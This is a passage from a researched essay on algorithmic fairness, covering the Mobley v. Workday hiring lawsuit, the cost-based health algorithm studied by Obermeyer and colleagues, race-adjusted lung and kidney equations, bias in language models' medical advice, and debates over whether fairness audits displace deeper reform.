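A second objection applies when many employers use the same tool. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, all five will reject about three people. If they all use the same tool, and it gives each applicant the same result every time, all five will reject 2,000. Each employer's true-positive rate is 80% in both cases, so an auditor who checks each employer separately will find no difference.

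The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rejection by one employer may not wrong anyone, but systematic exclusion from a large share of jobs does. There is also an economic objection, since Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that employers who all adopt the same algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own judgment.

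The size of this problem in real hiring is still unknown. Human recruiters share prejudices too, so their mistakes are not independent. Software that compares a résumé with a particular job posting will give the same person different scores for different jobs. Researchers could measure the effect by following applicants across employers, but vendors and employers hold the records.

The third objection is that an auditor accepts the jobs as they are. Suppose a chain of shops hires cashiers at $15 an hour from a pool that is mostly women and drivers at $25 from a pool that is mostly men. If it selects men and women at equal rates for each job, it passes both audits, but most of the women still earn the lower wage. As in Fish and Stark's model of a hiring market, equal selection rates also don't show whether the wage is decent. Labour statistics document occupational segregation thoroughly,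 and the Facebook study suggests that advertising algorithms may add to it. No study cited here tests the argument that audits help to preserve it.

A lender has little power over rents, but the chain of shops sets its own wages and decides where to advertise, so it could extend its review to both without waiting for anyone else.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit over these tools began in February 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and that every one rejected him. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. The plaintiffs also allege that the software learns from employers' existing workforces and so reproduces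 their biases. Workday denies this and says its tools consider only qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern who can be sued, under which laws, and with what evidence.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software, but she rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate. In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action over age discrimination. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes the standard at that stage as close to mere plausibility. Workday could challenge the decision after the two sides had exchanged evidence.

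In March 2026, Judge Lin held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees from disparate impact. In June she held that the plaintiffs could use California law even if they lived elsewhere, because they had adequately alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and a new theory that Workday was itself the employer. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early.

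Workday has said publicly that it tests its tools for bias. In the remaining ruling, from May, a magistrate judge decided that the plaintiffs cannot see the test data, because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The plaintiffs also failed to obtain customers' applicant records through Workday, because the court was not persuaded that Workday controls them. A company can thus advertise that it audits itself while keeping the results secret from people who say its tools harmed them.

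The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify the case as a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's response of 10 November, which opposed certification and asked the judge to break up the age collective that more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records exchanged in the case do not include it. If that is right, nobody has been able to publicly calculate the ratio that the four-fifths rule requires for age.

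Workday's argument about causation is stronger. It says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Long runs of rejection can also occur without bias. According to figures the plaintiffs cite, applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. To show that the software caused a disparity, the plaintiffs will need to compare outcomes for similar applicants with and without it.

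Psychological evidence weakens Workday's argument that people make the decisions. Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The experiment did not involve Workday's products or professional recruiters' daily work, but it shows that the person making the final decision may not decide independently of the AI.

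Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will decide whether the applicants can pursue their claims together. This matters because a single rejected applicant can rarely afford the statistical analysis that a disparate impact case requires.

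## Health: when the measure of need is itself unequal

The applicants suing Workday have had to argue without records of how its software scored them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained such records for an algorithm widely used in health care, including its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later outcomes. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, and worked out why.

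### A score that predicted cost

The algorithm helped a large academic hospital choose patients for a care-management programme, which offers people with complex illnesses help such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred the rest of the top 45% to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

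The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The developer used expected cost as a proxy for need. This choice was common in the industry and had some basis, since sicker people usually receive more care.

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Ranking patients by accurately predicted cost would therefore place a Black patient below an equally ill white patient.

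Obermeyer and colleagues tested a version of calibration. If R is the score and Y is the outcome, the test asks whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The answer depends on what Y stands for:

| Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the cutoff for automatic enrolment | 4.8 | 3.8 |

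The score would have passed an audit against cost, the variable it was built to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by running the same test against illness instead. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. One target was avoidable costs, meaning the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

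| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, to 26.7%. The study is better known for a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which comes from a simulation. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used illnesses that patients actually had during the year, which no model could know in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by retraining its model.

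Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They began an unpaid collaboration to build better measures of health into a future version. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers also offered other organisations free help removing bias from health algorithms. Journalists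 identified the developer as Optum, and New York regulators told its parent company, UnitedHealth, either to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it.

This case is among the best evidence for the defenders of metrics, because a comparison between groups revealed a serious fault and a technical change could repair much of it without a racial quota. But a poorly chosen metric could have made matters worse, as equalizing error rates did in the similar care programme that Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied.

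The repair did not change why the health system spent less on Black patients. It also helped only people in the hospital's records, and the study included no one without insurance. The new target may carry over some of the old inequality because a chronic condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it. People who reach care late, like the women in poorer areas who started breast screening years later than others, may appear healthier in their records than they are. Laboratory results provide a partial check, but only for patients who had the tests.

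Still, the decision matters more here than in Kasirzadeh's story of Mandy, whose loan was likely to leave her worse off. Extra appointments and nurse-coordinated care directly address some of the reasons sick people go without treatment. Better selection can therefore reduce part of the underlying inequality, but only for those who enrol.

### "Valued less"

In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary that *Science* published with the study, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin welcomed the findings but criticised how the researchers described the cause. They had written that "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health system reduced the patients' use of care. Benjamin attributed this to structural and interpersonal racism, and wrote that Black patients do not cost less so much as "they are valued less". She also objected to explanations based on Black patients'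 lack of trust, because she thought the medical industry had not been trustworthy.

To show how past discrimination enters present data, Benjamin imagined the cost-based tool in use in 1951, when Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with what turned out to be cancer. In her scenario, the tool underestimates Lacks's needs because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the hospital sends her home and she dies after the cancer advances. The real Lacks was treated in a segregated ward and also died. Benjamin argues that a system that doesn't use race as an input can produce results similar to those of openly racist institutions when it relies on their records. She calls such systems the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow segregation laws.

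Benjamin is right that cost would be a better measure of need if health systems spent equally on equally sick people. But the study by Obermeyer and colleagues cannot show how much of the $1,801 gap comes from racism within medicine. They also mention transport, childcare and inflexible jobs, which affect poor patients of every race. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that those with Black doctors accepted more preventive care. This supports the view that interactions between doctors and patients matter, but the trial does not measure the other causes.

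The division matters because it affects the choice of remedy, such as a bus route or a change in how doctors treat patients. Benjamin proposes tools that assess how institutions produce risk instead of assessing individuals. A hospital could start by using its existing data to compare what each of its clinics spends on equally ill Black and white patients. This group comparison would help find where the gap arises.

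### Race in the spirometer

In lung testing, the adjustment for race was built into the instrument. A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out. Clinicians compare the result with the volume they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height:

Percentage of expected = measured volume / expected volume × 100

A lung test usually counts as normal if the worker breathes out at least 80% of the expected volume. If the expected volume is 4 litres and a worker breathes out 3, the result is 75%, which suggests a problem. For decades, the expected volume also depended on race. In an interview with Brown University (2013), Lundy Braun, who wrote a history of the spirometer, said that the adjustment lowered the norm for Black people by about 13%. For a Black worker, the expected volume in this example would then be 3.48 litres, and the same breath would score 86%,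 which counts as normal. A Black worker could therefore need more lung damage than a white worker to qualify for compensation.

The belief behind the adjustment is older than the spirometer, as Thomas Jefferson wrote of a difference in the structure of Black people's lungs in the 1780s. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, draw on Braun's work to trace what followed. John Hutchinson invented the spirometer in London in the mid-19th century, and Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor in the American South, used one to compare enslaved Black people with free white people. He found that the Black people's lung function was about 20% lower and took this as evidence that they were biologically suited to slavery. A large study of Civil War soldiers, published in 1869, appeared to confirm the difference, according to *Science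 reflects history as society influences science*.

Researchers mostly attributed the lung capacity gap between Black and white people to biology and overlooked malnutrition, bad housing and poor medical care. The Black mathematician Kelly Miller challenged this reasoning, with little effect. In 1974 a study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference between Black and white men, and manufacturers programmed versions of that figure into spirometers around the world. Braun found that only 6% of the papers she reviewed considered socioeconomic factors.

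The spirometer also has a colonial history. *Race Rather than Environment in the Spirometer*, a review of Braun's book, notes that Braun follows the instrument from Victorian London to the gold mines of South Africa. Horsfall and colleagues mention a critic in apartheid South Africa who argued for a single standard so that workers of every race would receive equal protection and compensation. This is a more direct case of colonial continuity than most of the AI examples above, because the same racial categories and measurement passed from one period to the next.

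In Baltimore in 1999, about 15,000 asbestos cases were waiting for a hearing when the manufacturer Owens Corning asked the court to set a stricter standard for Black workers. Braun (2014) recounts in *Twisting Lung Function Measurements Based on Race* that the judge refused, although the American Thoracic Society's guidelines supported race-specific criteria. Braun insists that mainstream and mostly well-intentioned scientists maintained race adjustment. This fits Young's account of injustice that persists through accepted rules, even though this rule began in a defence of slavery.

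The adjustment resembles a fairness metric. The race-specific equations set the lower limit of normal so that 5% of healthy non-smokers in each group fall below it, which equalizes false-positive rates across races. But this works only if the "healthy" people in each group are equally healthy. Gaffney, Woolhandler and Himmelstein warn that the equations may "adjust away" harm from dirtier air, dirtier jobs and worse medical care. If they are right, the lung test is a case of equal error rates concealing a structural cause.

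### Who gains from race-neutral lung tests

In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended equations that average the expected values across racial groups. Researchers have projected what a complete switch would do in the United States:

| Projected change | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of non-obstructive lung impairment | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Ratings of moderate or severe impairment, which can bring compensation | +638,000 | −938,000 |
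| People whose lung function would disqualify them from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

Hispanic people would also have fewer findings of non-obstructive impairment. The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job, so they overstate the number who would gain or lose work.

A diagnosis can thus bring treatment and money, but it can also lead to someone losing a job or not being offered an operation. Horsfall and colleagues cite an experiment with hypothetical cases in which surgeons recommended lung-cancer surgery for 79% of Black patients under the old equations and 53% under the new ones. With fewer recommendations, some patients would avoid a dangerous operation, but others would lose the chance of a cure.

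Both sets of equations predict symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer either one. The new equations detect more true disease among Black patients but also produce more false alarms. Among white and Hispanic patients, they produce fewer false alarms but miss more true disease, so some people with early disease may now get a normal result.

*From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) argues for switching to the new equations, citing evidence that Black patients whom they reclassify as abnormal go on to lose lung function faster, which suggests that the disease is real. Both authors belong to an American Thoracic Society alliance on equity in lung testing. *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic* (Wallbanks, 2026) accepts the racist history but asks whether medicine is ready to ignore differences in lung function related to ancestry.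 The question is fair because, as Vyas and Levy acknowledge, no independent standard for lung function can show which equations are correct. But Wallbanks's objection supports research into ancestry and environment more than a single adjustment for everyone whom a clerk records as Black.

Hospitals have adopted the new equations unevenly. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its switch, citing the possible effects on disability payments and cancer surgery. It has also questioned the published estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. In a survey that Vyas and Levy discuss, about half of 66 clinicians, most of them academics, said their laboratories had switched. Only half correctly answered two questions about how the results would change.

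Removing race from the equations stops them from treating lower lung function in Black people as normal. The equations still do not measure exposure to pollution or asbestos, so a clinic would need to ask about housing and work to find the cause of a poor result.

### Kidney equations and lost waiting time

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and a higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys. Until recently, the common American equation raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle and so produced more creatinine.

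In the United States, adults who have not started dialysis begin to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 20 without the adjustment had an adjusted estimate of 23.2, which was too high to qualify. The patient had to wait until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17.2.

In 2021 two leading kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. Unlike lung function, kidney function has a direct measurement that researchers can use as a check, although it is too cumbersome for routine care. Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the equations with it:

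| Equation | Median error for Black patients | Median error for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The difference between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5 units. Someone who judged the equations only by that difference would keep race. Part of the argument for removing it is that an estimate that is too high delays care, and Black Americans develop kidney failure at more than three times the rate of white Americans. But other patients may now qualify later than they should. As with thin credit files, better information does more to reduce this conflict than moving a threshold. Equations that combine creatinine with a second blood marker, cystatin C, are more accurate and have smaller differences between groups.

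The American transplant network also tried to correct past decisions. From January 2023 it required hospitals to identify Black candidates on the waiting list whom the old equation had delayed and to get their lost waiting time restored. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024 more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Some of them would have received one without the policy. Because donated kidneys are scarce, the change also moved other patients back in the queue, although they had been ahead partly because of the faulty equation.

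This remedy went further than correcting the formula, because it restored something people had lost. But it still depended on earlier access to care. Candidates needed old test results to show when they would have qualified, and people whose doctors never referred them for a transplant gained nothing.

### Advice from language models

The question of how to measure need also arises with language models, which can summarise a patient's notes or recommend what to do next. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient's background. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate.

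*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested summaries of real case notes for 617 people receiving social care in England. Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more prominently and in more serious language than women's when only the gender in the notes differed. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. If a care worker relied on Gemma's summaries to decide who needed help, a woman could receive less help than a man with the same notes.

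A language model's medical advice can depend on how patients write as well as who they are. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain wording to patients' messages. The models became 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. People with limited English or little experience of computers are more likely to write such messages, so a model could disadvantage them even without information about which group they belong to.

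Companies have since released stronger models, and the résumé audits showed that the direction of bias can change between model generations. These studies are therefore better evidence that developers should test each model than of how today's models behave. The cost algorithm also makes clear a limit of paired tests, which keep the medical record the same and so cannot reveal that it is incomplete because doctors missed earlier illnesses.

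### Tools built for other patients

Medical tools reflect assumptions from the places where they were developed. Fabian and colleagues (2022) measured kidney function directly in Malawi, South Africa and Uganda and found that the usual creatinine equations overestimated it. The adjustment for Black patients, which came from American data, made the error worse. Direct measurement identified more than twice as many people with poor kidney function as the equations did. Health ministries that relied on the equations would have planned for far too little kidney disease.

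Sometimes a tool is accurate but the clinic lacks what the tool requires. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs, used at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too low in quality, often because of poor lighting. Clinics had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey. Accuracy scores for each group would leave these patients out if they counted only the images the system accepted.

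A 2025 study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health was more encouraging. It covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one, though patients did not report significantly better outcomes. Both organisations had an interest in the result, but it still weakens any general claim that imported AI fails poorer health systems. Penda had adapted the assistant to local guidelines and its clinicians' routines, and the Thai clinics' experience suggests that such adaptation is important.

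### What US rules cover

In 2024 the US health department issued the main American rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule forbids hospitals and insurers to discriminate through tools that support decisions about patients' care, whether or not the tools use AI. From May 2025 it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

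A separate rule required makers of certified health-record software to tell hospitals how certain predictive tools work and how developers tested them for fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing those requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

The 2024 ban is harder to enforce against unintended harm because the federal government has retreated from disparate impact. The April 2025 executive order applies to health agencies as well as lending regulators. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights statute that section 1557 relies on to prohibit race discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over unintended effects under Title VI, and courts have disagreed about whether section 1557 gives patients broader rights.

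The duty to check a tool's inputs suits the old lung and kidney equations, which used race openly, much better than the cost algorithm, which did not use race. To discover that algorithm's problem, a hospital would have needed to compare the health of Black and white patients with equal scores.

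## Whether fairness work displaces deeper reform

Retraining the health algorithm could correct its scores but not the unequal spending behind them. Critics draw three conclusions from cases like this, and each needs its own evidence.

The mildest criticism is that fairness work is insufficient. To show this, a critic only has to find systems that pass fairness tests and still do harm. The usual definition of fairness makes such cases likely. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 literature reviews from software engineering. All 45 defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how results are distributed, though 19 also considered how decisions are made.

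A stronger claim is that fairness work makes harmful systems seem more legitimate. Evidence for this would have to show that people accept a system more readily because it passed a fairness test. A researcher could describe the same system to two groups, tell only one that it had passed, and compare how many people in each group want the system stopped.

The strongest claim is that fairness work displaces deeper reform by using up attention, money or political will that the reform needs. Testing this claim requires estimating what would have happened without the fairness work. If a city corrects its welfare algorithm but leaves benefits low, the correction displaced reform only if the city would have been more likely to raise benefits without it.

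### Why reformers chose fairness

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes co-writing the textbook that contains *Classification* as an "exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the organisation that runs it and the people it affects, so it is a mistake to look for fairness in the algorithm's statistics alone.

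Narayanan asks what would follow if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS scores. A court that used risk scores to detain people before trial would still be jailing them for what they might do, and defendants would still struggle to challenge the scores. Narayanan does not settle whether such detention is legitimate, but thinks the focus on disparities has drawn attention away from that question.

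The focus on fairness won many allies because it offered each something different. Computer scientists got a well-defined mathematical problem they could solve without studying courts or employers. Legal scholars got new questions under established laws, and companies had to listen because they could be sued. Journalists got a story that readers understood at once, since a gap between Black and white defendants provokes more outrage than a missing appeals procedure. Civil rights groups could draw new attention to old inequalities, partly because bias is easier to measure in one algorithm than in thousands of human decisions.

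Fairness also seemed to let advocates avoid the fight over redistribution, because they could present their demands as enforcement of existing discrimination law. Narayanan thinks they can't avoid it, because no calculation can establish how strongly to correct a disparity, and the political argument returns once opponents see the correction as affirmative action. The mortgage lenders suing New Jersey make much the same objection.

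### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical principles or tests to avoid regulation or more costly changes. In Narayanan's account, companies found fairness less threatening than calls for systemic reform, so they adopted it under names such as "responsible AI" and reduced it to vague principles that technical adjustments could satisfy. Vendors of hiring software publicised their bias audits but avoided independent tests of whether their products worked. Narayanan calls such audits "a bandage for a bandage", because the software itself distracts from a hiring process that employers do not know how to fix.

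This behaviour fits the claim about legitimacy, but a vendor's publicity shows only what the vendor hoped customers would believe.

Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, uses Rodrigo Ochigame's research to give an older example from insurance. When American civil rights and feminist activists challenged insurers for setting prices by risk group, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a technical and apolitical standard. The debate shifted from whether insurers should classify people this way to whether their predictions were accurate, which helped the industry evade regulation.

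The episode shows that a technical definition of fairness can obstruct reform. But the insurers promoted that definition against the activists, so the episode is weaker evidence that a metric reformers choose will distract them.

### A thin record

Narayanan judges that the fairness movement has done little to prevent harm from automated decisions, but he credits it with the sustained public pressure behind some successful changes. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, and British police changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. The repair of the health algorithm was another success.

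In many cases, the disparity was a symptom of a failing institution, and repairing the institution would take a separate reform movement. In others, people mainly lacked an explanation or a chance to appeal. Companies and agencies resist providing these because both require staff, and they often automated to save on staff. The Dutch government, for example, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud after using an algorithm to profile them. Equalizing the rate of false accusations across ethnic groups would not have given any of those parents a hearing.

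This record supports the claim that fairness work is insufficient. Narayanan is more cautious about the claim that it displaces deeper reform, conceding that this is "hard to test empirically" and that fairness work may be ineffective rather than harmful.

### Amazon's delivery map

Some disputes persist because people disagree about what a company owes. In 2016 Amazon used data to choose the neighbourhoods where it would offer free same-day delivery, and said it had considered only cost and efficiency. Bloomberg found that the service covered more than double the share of white residents that it did of Black residents. Narayanan suspects that the data reflected residential segregation and differences in income and shopping. He considers the result unjust because it perpetuates those inequalities.

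It is harder to say how much of the gap Amazon should close. Imagine a city with 100,000 Black and 100,000 white residents, where the profitable delivery area covers 40% of the Black residents and 80% of the white ones. Covering each additional resident costs the company $5 a year. The four-fifths rule would require it to cover 64% of Black residents, which would cost $120,000 a year. Demographic parity at 80% would cost $200,000 a year. The company could also reach parity by withdrawing service from 40,000 white residents, which would help nobody. Equal opportunity, with profitability as the target variable, would require no change, because the company already serves everyone it can serve at a profit.

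Narayanan argues that scholars cannot settle the question by defending one fairness criterion over another. He thinks it should be decided through democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. Scholars can try to change public opinion, but a correction that the public rejects will meet fierce resistance, and redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States.

A stricter view is that redistribution should be left to elected governments. Engineers have no mandate to decide who should pay for past injustice, whereas legislators do, and voters can remove them. A legislature can also spread the cost across all taxpayers and address housing and incomes, while Amazon can change little more than where it delivers. Governments have long made such decisions about postal service by requiring delivery to unprofitable areas.

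This is a good argument about who should set a general duty, but it doesn't settle what Amazon should do until a legislature acts. Minimising cost is also a choice about who gets the service. Elected governments helped create American residential segregation, so their failure to act is poor evidence that the resulting gaps are acceptable.

Under public pressure after Bloomberg's report, Amazon extended the service to Roxbury, a largely Black part of Boston that it had left out, and promised to do the same in the Bronx and on Chicago's South Side. A comparison between groups had started the argument, but no metric determined how far Amazon should extend the service.

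### Do voluntary measures weaken the demand for law?

Experiments on environmental policy offer some support for displacement. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. In a 2019 article for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Malhotra explained that companies may use such programmes to signal that they are solving the problem themselves.

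Bias audits could have the same effect if a whole industry adopted them. But the experiments did not involve algorithms, and they could not show whether legislatures passed fewer laws as a result. And unlike a voluntary programme, an independent audit can publicly expose a failure.

### When audits end a system

Audits have helped to get harmful systems removed, which suggests that fairness work does not mainly protect such systems. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with an organisation abandoning the system. It reports that large audits were highly effective. Many organisations cited Gender Shades, the study that exposed high error rates for women with darker skin, when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a child-welfare screening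 tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, which had prompted a US senator to ask about racial bias.

Johnson and colleagues also found evidence that supports the critics. Repairs did not help people who objected to a system's existence, and most organisations that abandoned an algorithm did not reopen its past decisions. Because the researchers chose well-documented cases, 24 out of 40 can't be taken as the success rate of campaigns in general.

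Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated government systems that agencies had paused, cancelled or banned, and counted the reasons. A case could have more than one:

| Factor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Official doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
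| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |

Officials thus acted more often on doubts about whether a system worked than on concerns about bias. The list of cancelled systems includes the British police tool that Narayanan counts as a partial success, so repairing it did not keep it in use for long. But the list cannot show how many other systems stayed in use because an audit reassured people.

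### Amsterdam's fair algorithm

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm provides evidence for both sides. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which would select welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients. The city removed age and some other variables in response to the council's comments. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

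The city continued the project, and its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register listed the bias analysis among the pilot's advantages. Fairness work therefore helped officials justify the project in public, though it did not persuade the council.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's tests of its model. The first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Developers changed the weights on the training data, and most of that gap disappeared. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

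The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes the project's end partly to political pressure. Bias testing helped stop a system that welfare recipients had opposed. However, the city ended the project 20 months after the council had asked it to, having spent hundreds of thousands of euros on it. It is unknown whether the city would otherwise have spent the money on improving the welfare system.

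### What measurement can contribute

Defenders of measurement can accept that displacement is a real danger. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, warn that equalising college offers could become a substitute for the harder work of improving schools in poor neighbourhoods. They still think computing research can support structural reform in four ways, each with its own risk:

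| Role | Contribution | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Measures a problem without claiming to solve it | Institutions aim for the measure itself, as employers do with the four-fifths rule |
| Formalisation | Makes an institution state its goal exactly | Goals that are hard to quantify drop out |
| Rebuttal | Shows that a technical plan cannot work | Officials ask for a better tool when they should have none |
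| Synecdoche, a part standing for the whole | Uses interest in algorithms to draw attention to an older problem | The algorithm takes attention from other causes and remedies |

Requiring officials to write down a formal objective can expose a political choice behind an apparently shared goal, so that the public can debate that choice. Suppose an agency wants to protect families from financial ruin but can subsidise only one of two households. A subsidy would cut the first household's risk from 50% to 20%, or the second's from 90% to 80%. An agency that wants the fewest ruined households should help the first, while one that wants to reduce the highest risk should help the second.

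Abebe and colleagues illustrate rebuttal with a US immigration agency's plan to use an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would contribute positively to society. Computing experts told the agency that no computational method could assess this reliably, and it later dropped the plan. The impossibility theorems are also a rebuttal to the hope that a better algorithm could satisfy every fairness criterion. These examples show that technical work can help reformers, but not how often it does.

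Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make a different case for measurement in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). People who discriminate may hide their reasons or not know them, whereas an algorithm's designers have to make choices that an investigator can examine. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) adds that questioning human decision-makers and testing them for bias almost certainly costs more than examining a model. Amsterdam's experience supports the comparison. While developing Smart Check, the city also tested its caseworkers and found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

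But this advantage depends on access. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* calls for regulating how developers design algorithms, and warns that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect. The applicants suing Workday already face that problem because they cannot see its bias tests.

Leben (2025), in *AI Fairness*, defends metrics as a practical necessity. An institution usually cannot satisfy all of them, so it has to choose one it can justify. He bases his own framework on Rawls's theory of justice and considers when the sacrifices fairness requires are acceptable.

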